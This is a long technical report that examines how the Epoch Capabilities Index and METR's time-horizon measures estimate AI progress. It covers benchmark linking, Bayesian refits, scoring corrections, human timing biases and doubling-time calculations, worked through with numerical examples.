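To see how the links work, suppose every slope is 1 and the easiest of three benchmarks has a difficulty of 0. The log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark then equal the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

Model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a medium one. Model B has no score on the easy benchmark, but it scores 85% on the medium one and 10% on a hard one.

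1. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so A has a capability of 2.20.
2. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, so the middle benchmark is 1.39 above A, at 3.58.
3. The log-odds of 85% are 1.73, so B is 1.73 above the middle benchmark, at 5.32.
4. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20, so the hard benchmark is 2.20 above B, at 7.52.

Now change a single score, so that A gets 10% on the middle benchmark instead of 20%:

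| | A scores 20% on the middle benchmark | A scores 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Middle benchmark | 3.58 | 4.39 |
| Model B | 5.32 | 6.13 |
| Hard benchmark | 7.52 | 8.33 |

Model B's scores are the same in both columns, but its capability rises by 0.81 and its lead over A grows by 26%, because everything above the weak link moves with it. The example has four scores and four unknowns, so the fit is always perfect and there is no way to tell from the data that A's score was a fluke. If ten models had taken both the easy and the middle benchmark, one odd score would have moved the upper part of the scale by only about a tenth as much.

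A thin link is even less reliable when the benchmarks' slopes are unknown. If the middle benchmark had a slope of 0.5, the original scores would put B at 8.44 instead of 5.32. Estimating that slope requires several models of different capabilities that neither fail nor ace the benchmark.

According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for an internal version of the index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have results both on the added benchmarks and in the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

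### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's public index has grown quickly. In late 2025 it used 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with published values for 264 models. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because their data are sparse.

The scale no longer depends on WinoGrande. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes both the zero and the unit. The two models are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one of those units equals about 24 points on the index.

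Epoch has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch publishes the mean of these values with a 90% interval. Capabilities and difficulties can take any value within wide limits, so the old penalty no longer pulls them towards zero.

Least squares treats a gap of two percentage points as equally important everywhere on the curve. The new Bayesian fit assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%, so a small gap there counts for more. Under least squares, a score of 98% carries roughly 1/160 as much information about a model's capability as a score of 50%. Under the Bayesian fit, it carries about 1/13 as much. Nearly saturated benchmarks therefore contribute more than before, but mistakes in their answer keys also distort the capability estimates more.

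Epoch corrects for such mistakes when it knows about them. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of those in Tiers 1 to 3. A perfect model would therefore score only about 57%, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 57% count as 100%. A raw score of 50% becomes 88%, which implies a much stronger model. Epoch also sets the score expected from random guessing to zero, so 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%.

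To enter the index, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after these corrections. This excludes models that have been tested only on benchmarks that are saturated or far too hard for them. It also keeps out a very strong new model until people have run it on four benchmarks that are hard enough, much as METR withholds time horizons it isn't confident about.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

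### New benchmarks look harder than they are

Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark. These scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a tiny difference in score implies a large difference in difficulty. Suppose a model with a capability of 5 is the only one to take a new benchmark of 50 problems, and the slope is 1. If it solves one problem, the benchmark's difficulty is estimated at 8.9, and if it solves two, at 8.2. Near the middle of the curve, solving one more problem would change the estimate by less than 0.1.

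The difficulty estimate also depends on the slope. If the true slope is 2, solving one problem in 50 implies a difficulty of about 7. A fit that assumes a slope of 1 would overestimate the difficulty by almost two units, and low scores alone can't correct the error.

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they give these benchmarks much wider error bars. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is 0.7 too high, the first model to score 50% on it will also be rated 0.7 too capable, unless the model's other scores pull its rating down. The top of the index is therefore its least reliable part, as it is in METR's suite.

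### What counts as one benchmark

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, so MMLU, a broad knowledge test with roughly 16,000 questions, contributes a single number. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted as wide a range of difficulty as possible, and question-level results don't exist for many benchmarks.

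As a result, the index depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend collecting question-level data.

The current list includes several closely related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which both test computer use. Nobody has split a benchmark just to influence the index, but a model that is unusually good at abstract puzzles still gains from both versions of ARC-AGI. The fit treats the two versions as separate evidence, so its intervals are probably too narrow as well. Epoch avoids one case of double counting by using only the newer score when a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

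### Scores from different test conditions

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14, mostly old and easy ones, from developers' own reports. Prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets differ between these sources. When Epoch's own repeated runs gave a different score from the one others had reported, it attributed the difference to test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts.

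Settings can change a model's position a lot. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a mock mathematics olympiad without extended reasoning and 78% with it. Epoch AI then listed the two settings separately, at 138.1 and 142.5 points.

Epoch now combines the settings and uses a model's best score on each benchmark. This is a sensible measure of what a model can do, but it favours models that people test more often. If each score has a typical random error of three percentage points, the best score from five equally good settings will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Leading models probably benefit most, since people test them most.

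Developers may also report only flattering results or train their models for particular benchmarks. To limit selective reporting, Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between these models and the leading closed ones.

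Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of inflation. They took benchmarks from 2024 or later and fitted the index separately to nine that a major developer had reported results on and ten that none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress. Repeated random splits of the benchmarks produced differences that large fairly often, with *p*-values between 0.10 and 0.37. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that inflation is absent. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of a few months, and a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it.

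### Refits change old values

Every new score enters a joint fit, so it can move models that nobody has tested again. This table compares values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, with the values of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Earlier fit | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
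| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 137.6 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Most changes are small compared with the published intervals, which are several points wide, but even small changes can alter a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier fit and slightly behind it in September. New scores for these models probably account for some of the changes, so the table does not isolate the effect of refitting.

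The slope also changes between fits, at least over short periods. Between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the index rose 12.7 points a year in the earlier fit and 11.3 in the later one, a drop of 11%. Over the longer period from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, the slope drops by only 5%.

Fixing the index's scale to two reference models hides part of any revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 413 days apart and are always 20 points apart, so the index grows at 17.7 points a year between them regardless of the data. If new benchmarks showed that the real gap between these two models was smaller than it had seemed, it would stay at 20 points on the index and all the other gaps would grow. Epoch says that the slope of the index is meaningful only in comparison with other slopes.

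### One number for several skills

The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues know this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It works quite well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

The remaining errors have a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models do the opposite. In an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham looked for the few dimensions that best account for benchmark scores. The first was general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

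Specialisation can reverse the order of the leading models. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra has 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software engineering. Astra leads the general index by two points but trails Fable by three in software engineering. Which model is ahead on the general index depends on how many mathematics and software benchmarks Epoch includes.

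The mix of benchmarks in an index also affects its trend. If developers put most of their effort into coding for a year, an index with many coding benchmarks will rise faster than one with few, though neither index would be wrong.

In 2026, another group of researchers replaced the single number with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy QA (the ability measured by older question-answering benchmarks). They wanted to put people and models on the same scale. A single axis can't rank both correctly, because people find ARC-AGI easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version.

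The data hardly support four axes. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program settled on two different sets of axes. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds some progress into the estimates, which is a problem for measuring progress. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and moved the dates at which AI would overtake them by months or years.

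Developers last ran the eight benchmarks most typical of the fourth axis on models from mid-2024 or earlier. A single index can still connect those benchmarks to today's models through the model generations in between, but this requires assuming that all the benchmarks measure the same ability.

An index can't measure skills that its benchmarks don't test, whatever axes it uses. Ho and colleagues note that their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning and often lacks realism. Hong gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

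### The trend and how far it depends on the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the capability scores of models that were the best available when released, starting in 2023. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points on the present scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The growth looks close to linear, even though the capability scores were estimated without information about release dates or computing power. They also found signs of a breakpoint in 2024.

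They then varied their choices to see how much the results depended on them:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median trend of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| Fixed a different benchmark instead of WinoGrande | Small changes in capabilities |
| Required less overlap between benchmarks | Similar capabilities, but more models with implausible values |
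| Replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | An almost identical fit (*R*² of 0.868 against 0.864) |
| Included models from before 2023 | Trend of 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46) |

The random deletions are the most useful check on whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks. Apart from a few extreme cases, they changed the trend by at most about 20% in either direction. METR's estimate of the growth rate since 2023 rose by 26% when METR revised its task suite in January 2026. This comparison somewhat favours the index, because deleting benchmarks from a collection is a milder test than adding different ones. For example, if the whole collection has too much mathematics, most random samples from it will too.

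Extending the period made the largest difference. It slowed the trend by 24%, from 0.55 to 0.42, and the two intervals barely overlap, though Ho and colleagues call the result similar overall. They prefer the shorter period because the earlier data are thin, with only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023. That is a fair reason to distrust the slower trend, but it also means we can't yet learn much from the index about progress before GPT-4, whereas METR's series goes back to GPT-2.

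Epoch AI has since updated the trend with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models passes 166 in late September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which researchers were already testing that month, later scored exactly 166. One model is a small test, but the line predicted its score without being fitted to it.

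The index is also still fairly precise for the top models. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the September data, scored 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about five and a half months of progress. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months at four months per doubling. Using 95% rather than 90% intervals explains only a small part of this difference. The index has an advantage near the ceiling because anyone's new benchmark can extend it, while METR has to build and time its own tasks.

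### From index points to hours

An index value has no meaning in everyday terms, so Ho and colleagues looked for a way to translate it into METR's time horizons. They took the models with a horizon on METR's original suite, fitted a line to about 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The result was

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with an *R*² of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores. An *R*² of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because capabilities and horizons both rose throughout the period, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate strongly.

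Checking the formula against individual models, including later ones, is a better test. In the table below, the predictions for the last four models use their September 2026 index values, converted to the paper's units. METR's figures come from its original suite for the first five models and from TH1.1 for the others.

| Model | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate | Estimate divided by prediction |
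|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 min | 5.4 min | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 min | 56 min | 1.5 |
| o3 | 108 min | 94 min | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 min | 86 min | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 181 min | 138 min | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 h | 5.9 h | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 h | 12.0 h | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 h | 6.4 h | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 h | 5.7 h | 0.7 |

The formula has worked well for models released after the paper, with all its predictions within a factor of two, about as wide as METR's own confidence intervals. The largest errors are for the three Claude models, whose horizons are 1.5 to 2 times as long as predicted. Claudiness would explain this, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. The formula gives 36 hours for GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, close to the work week in METR's November results. However, newer agreement between the formula and METR's results is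 no longer fully independent evidence, because Epoch now includes METR's horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks.

The formula also converts the trend into a doubling time. Ho and colleagues write in the main text that 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about five months. But at that rate the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, so it doubles every 4.1 months, which matches the four months they calculate in a footnote. Five months would match the lower end of the trend's interval, 0.45 units a year, while the upper end gives 3.4 months.

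A doubling time of four months agrees with other figures. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that gain takes 4.3 months. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time, for models since 2023 on TH1.1, was also 4.3 months.

Long forecasts with this formula are fragile because the horizon grows exponentially with capability. An error of 0.1 units in capability, about two months of progress, changes the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and convert it to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. However, their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours.

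## Whether human working time is a steady unit of difficulty

Converting index points into hours is informative only if an hour of human work is a steady unit of difficulty. METR fits a logistic curve in which each doubling of a task's human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount, however long the task is. If the drop varies with task length, equal steps on METR's chart don't correspond to equal gains in ability. Errors in the human times have a similar effect if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones.

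### Fitting the relationship between time and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's January 2026 suite, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Their baseline was METR's curve with a single slope β for all models. In their first alternative, they replaced log₂ *t* in that curve with a function of it:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α<sub>j</sub> is the ability of model *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The function *f* is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and it never slopes downwards, so a longer task can't count as easier. All the models share the same *f*. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, which didn't beat the baseline, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because the splines were separate.

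This version still gives every 20-minute task the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's second alternative, an item-response model, lets difficulty vary among tasks of the same length. A task's difficulty is *f*(log₂ *t*) plus two random amounts, one shared by its task family and one specific to the task. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs, so six identical results count for less than six independent ones. To find a time horizon, they average the predicted success rate over the possible difficulties of a task of a given length, then find the length at which this average is 50%.

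They compared the methods by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each method to four groups and predicting results in the fifth. They used four scoring rules, two of which test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, and three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 measures. Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12. These results aren't independent, because every measure uses the same runs. The improvement comes largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest models all three methods give nearly the same curve.

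### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's suite, the fitted relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

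Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time inside the flat stretch and by one unit outside it, and ability grows by two units a year. Models' true time horizon would take four months to rise from 3 to 30 minutes and another 20 months to reach five hours, so it would double every five weeks at first and every six months afterwards. The chart would show a burst of progress and then a sharp slowdown, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

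METR's published horizons mostly smooth out this effect because a straight line can't follow the flat stretch. For six models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR wrote in a March 2026 note that separating AI difficulty from human time was relatively unlikely to change horizons that much. This seems right for the strongest models but wrong for some older ones.

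Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the stretch is flat. Human time may be a poor predictor of difficulty for tasks of this length in general, or METR may happen to have chosen some hard three-minute tasks and some easy 20-minute ones. In an earlier discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's authors wrote that, among the suite's fully private tasks under one hour, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were more difficult at all. This is only weak evidence of the same problem, because the comparison used just 32 tasks.

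### Ability without the clock

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their item-response model without converting them into time. They shifted and rescaled the abilities to match METR's log horizons as closely as possible, since abilities have no natural zero or unit. The result nearly reproduces METR's chart, with an *R*² of 0.996.

Two quantities that rise together often have a high *R*², but the abilities match METR's chart even more closely than the same model's time horizons do. METR's line may therefore track general ability on the suite better than it tracks the length of tasks that models can do.

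The mathematics of the baseline helps explain this. If every model attempts every task equally often, then once the shared slope is set, a model's fitted ability depends only on its total number of passes, after METR's weighting for task families. In a suite of four unrelated tasks lasting 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, a model that passed only the two shortest would get the same horizon as one that passed only the two longest. The human times determine how a total score converts into minutes, but not which model ranks higher. METR's standard method fits a slope for each model, so it takes some account of which tasks a model passes, but its horizons are close to the baseline's.

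The match also depends on the flat stretch being short. A model's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, so an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes has little effect on it. If the relationship were further from a straight line, the two charts would no longer match. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if *f* is curved, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability. On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart is better evidence of steady growth in ability than of steady doubling in the length of tasks models can do.

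### Tasks longer than a day

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly linear relationship will hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours. If a month-long project is mostly a series of day-long steps that models can already do and check, difficulty might barely rise, and a small gain in ability would extend the horizon from days to months. If long projects instead depend on early decisions whose consequences appear only weeks later, difficulty might rise steeply, and the horizon would stall while models kept improving. A method that assumes a straight line can't detect either pattern.

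Long-range forecasts are very sensitive to whether human working time is a steady unit of difficulty. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts that an AI able to do any human work would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if such systems arrive. The timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Kwa writes that changing this parameter can move the predicted date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that little data is available to determine its value.

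The existing results don't show what shape future growth will take. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four growth curves fit METR's January data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Whose time counts

Even if difficulty rose evenly with human time, METR would still have to measure that time correctly. The errors that ErnestScribbler could test changed doubling times by less than 10%, but they affect the horizons much more. If the time measurements were systematically off by as much as people's times usually differ, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

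How long a task takes depends partly on whose work is measured. METR timed skilled professionals, but Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Either group is a valid choice, but the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR used the top engineers' times.

METR's decision to leave out failed attempts is harder to defend. According to Kwa, METR did this because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The alternative is *survival analysis*, which counts a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. If one person fails after six hours and another finishes in two, METR's human time for the task is two hours. Counting the failure as at least six hours raises the geometric mean to at least about 3.5 hours.

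The HCAST contributor gives a more extreme example. METR mostly stopped attempts at around eight hours and encouraged people to drop tasks if they were making no progress. A task equally likely to take any time from one to ten hours would therefore get about the same human time as one equally likely to take any time from one to 100 hours.

People fail more often on longer tasks, so this error could change the trend's slope as well as shift the whole line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, reports that people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short SWAA questions but only about half the time on the longer tasks. The effect on the slope appears small, though. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase that ErnestScribbler found from counting failures (28%) and the newest had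 the largest (47%), the difference would add only 0.2 doublings to the whole trend.

Estimated times may instead be too long. Nobody completed the HCAST contributor's task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours a tester reported. The contributor had recruited the tester, and METR paid both of them more if the reported time was longer. The contributor trusts the tester but doubts that such incentives generally produce accurate times. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

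If measured times are too short and estimated times too long, horizons will rise too quickly as models move from measured tasks to estimated ones. In 2025, the contributor found that removing the estimated tasks made almost no difference to the trend, probably because models failed most of them, but warned that this might change with better models. It probably has, since most of the longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite have estimated times, and the best models now pass many of them.

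METR replied that it would have liked to time people on every task but had already spent over $150,000 on timing. It also said it was most confident that its tasks showed some kind of exponential trend, less confident in the doubling time, even less in the exact horizons, and least confident that the results would carry over to real software work. ErnestScribbler's results support the order of the first three claims.

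### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the resulting error would change the slope of the trend line, which a constant error would not do.

Suppose the people METR timed on one-minute tasks were average, while those it timed on eight-hour tasks were 2.3 times as fast as average, with the advantage growing evenly in between. The two kinds of task are 8.9 doublings apart on METR's scale, but they would be 10.1 doublings apart for an average professional, or about 1.13 times as many. Correcting for this would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to about 115, which is a noticeable change but smaller than the one METR caused by revising its suite in January.

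The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's software engineers had more experience than its machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. If the less experienced group did more of the hard tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too long, which would make AI progress look faster than it is.

Results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, suggest that the choice of people can have a much larger effect. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's suite but only about 70 on SWE-bench Verified. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may understate the time an outside contractor would need, especially for the easier bugs.

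Suppose a newcomer needs an extra hour to understand the code before starting any repair:

| | Engineer who knows the code | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 5 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Hard bug | 240 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Difference | 5.6 doublings | 2.2 doublings |

A model that improves from fixing the easy bug to fixing the hard one gains two and a half times as many doublings when measured by the experienced engineer's times. Both sets of times are correct, so a doubling time applies to a particular group of workers as well as a particular set of tasks. Comparing doubling times from suites that used different groups can be very misleading.

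### Comparing AI with people who also fail

METR uses the same success threshold for tasks of every length, but people's success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's actual success rates instead. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours but was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

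This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Setting the two logistic curves equal shows why it can grow so fast:

$$\log_2 t_{\text{cross}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{AI}} - \alpha_{\text{people}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{people}}}$$

METR's participants had a flatter curve than most models, so they kept an advantage on very long tasks. As a model's slope approaches theirs, the denominator in the horizon calculation approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. The proposal calls this reasonable, because an infinite horizon would mean that AI was more reliable than people at every task length. Extrapolating the trend gave September 2026 as the date when the horizon would become infinite.

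The trouble is that the measure depends heavily on small differences in slope. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and three models all have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes:

| Model's slope | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8.5 hours |
| 0.50 | 34 hours |
| 0.45 | 546 hours |

The model in the last row has the longest human-relative horizon by far, but it is the least reliable of the three on short tasks. Much of the difference between the models' fitted slopes is probably noise, so the ranking means little.

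The measure can become very unstable, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's slope was so close to that of METR's participants that its human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The horizon fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that properly motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. The proposal does not present the larger figure as a literal estimate, and it calls for better human data.

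METR has given its participants' success rates little weight because it did not give people strong enough incentives to finish long tasks. Participants' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%, but this partly reflects METR's practice of stopping most attempts at about eight hours. The proposal acknowledges the weak incentives and tests higher rates. If people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, AI would overtake them at every task length in late December 2026. At 80%, the date would be April 2027.

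The objection to a fixed threshold is still a good one because, by METR's fitted curve, its participants would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so an AI system might outperform them long before its 50% horizon reached a month. But the existing data can support a doubling time of 1.9 months only for METR's particular participants under METR's rules.

### When a trend needs equal steps

Some critics go further and argue that no scale of AI capability has natural intervals. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown this for a capability scale. Test results can rank models, but analysts could stretch the top of the scale and squeeze the bottom, then fit the same results equally well by changing the shape of the success curve. In both METR's method and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the equal steps come from the choice of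 a logistic curve.

The same improvement can look large or small depending on the scale. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from about 5 hours to 12. That increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined when measured in hours, but only about a tenth of the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 when measured in doublings.

There is some reason to prefer doublings. People's working times vary by multiples, and psychologists often model the time a person needs as growing exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. If that is right, a steady rise in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in time horizons. This would also explain how the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise in a nearly straight line while horizons double every few months, since both would show the same progress on different scales.

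The critics are right that a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. But their argument doesn't make the horizon meaningless, because human time matters in its own right. Employers pay for hours of work, and a claim that models can complete tasks twice as long as before needs no theory of capability. What a trend claim requires depends on what it is about:

| Claim | Does it need equal steps in ability? |
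|---|---|
| A new model is better than the last one | No, only a scale that ranks them correctly |
| One developer's models went from one hour to four faster than another's | No, because both covered the same part of the scale |
| The horizon on a given suite has doubled every four months | No, but it needs consistent human times |
| AI ability improved faster in 2026 than in 2023 | Yes, because the models were on different parts of the scale |
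| The horizon will reach a month by a certain date | No, but difficulty must keep its relationship to human time on longer tasks |

An abrupt change of speed is a partial exception. Suppose ability grows at 10 units a year just before some date and at 20 just after it. Any smooth change of scale multiplies both rates by the same factor at that point, so the second is still twice the first. With a gradual speed-up, a change of scale can alter the ratio between the earlier and later rates, because models move to a different part of the scale while the speed-up happens.

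Even an abrupt change in a trend can be an artefact if the scale bends at that point, as METR's does at the edges of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. To rule this out, analysts need results from several models close to the breakpoint and a second measure whose scale doesn't bend at the same level of ability.

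## Trends on other kinds of tasks and other measures

METR's suites consist mainly of software tasks, so a steady doubling time on them might be specific to software. Evaluators can check this by computing time horizons for other kinds of work, or by using measures of progress that don't depend on how long tasks take humans.

### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR calculated time horizons from models' published scores on nine existing benchmarks. It ran hardly any new experiments, and most of the human times were much rougher than those for its own suite:

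| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa's own attempts at 28 questions, 24 of them correct |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rough times from practising for job interviews: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| OSWorld | Using a computer from screenshots | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for a 72% success rate |
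| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance between driver interventions, converted into time |

For some benchmarks, METR had results for single tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard ones, so it could estimate both the horizon and the slope β. For others it had only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite.

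This assumption can change the trend. If all the tasks in a benchmark take people equally long, each doubling of a model's horizon raises the log-odds of its score by β. When the score rises from 50% to 90%, the log-odds rise by 2.2. That is 3.7 doublings of the horizon if β is 0.6, but only 1.8 if β is 1.2. In general,

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\beta}{\text{growth in log-odds per unit of time}}$$

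LiveCodeBench has a much steeper slope than 0.6. When METR assumed 0.6 as a check, the horizons grew too fast. On METR's own suite, the rough method gave horizons within a factor of two of the standard ones, and usually within 25%.

Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's software tasks all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling these tasks were about two years behind. Part of the lag may come from poor tools, since the OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined.

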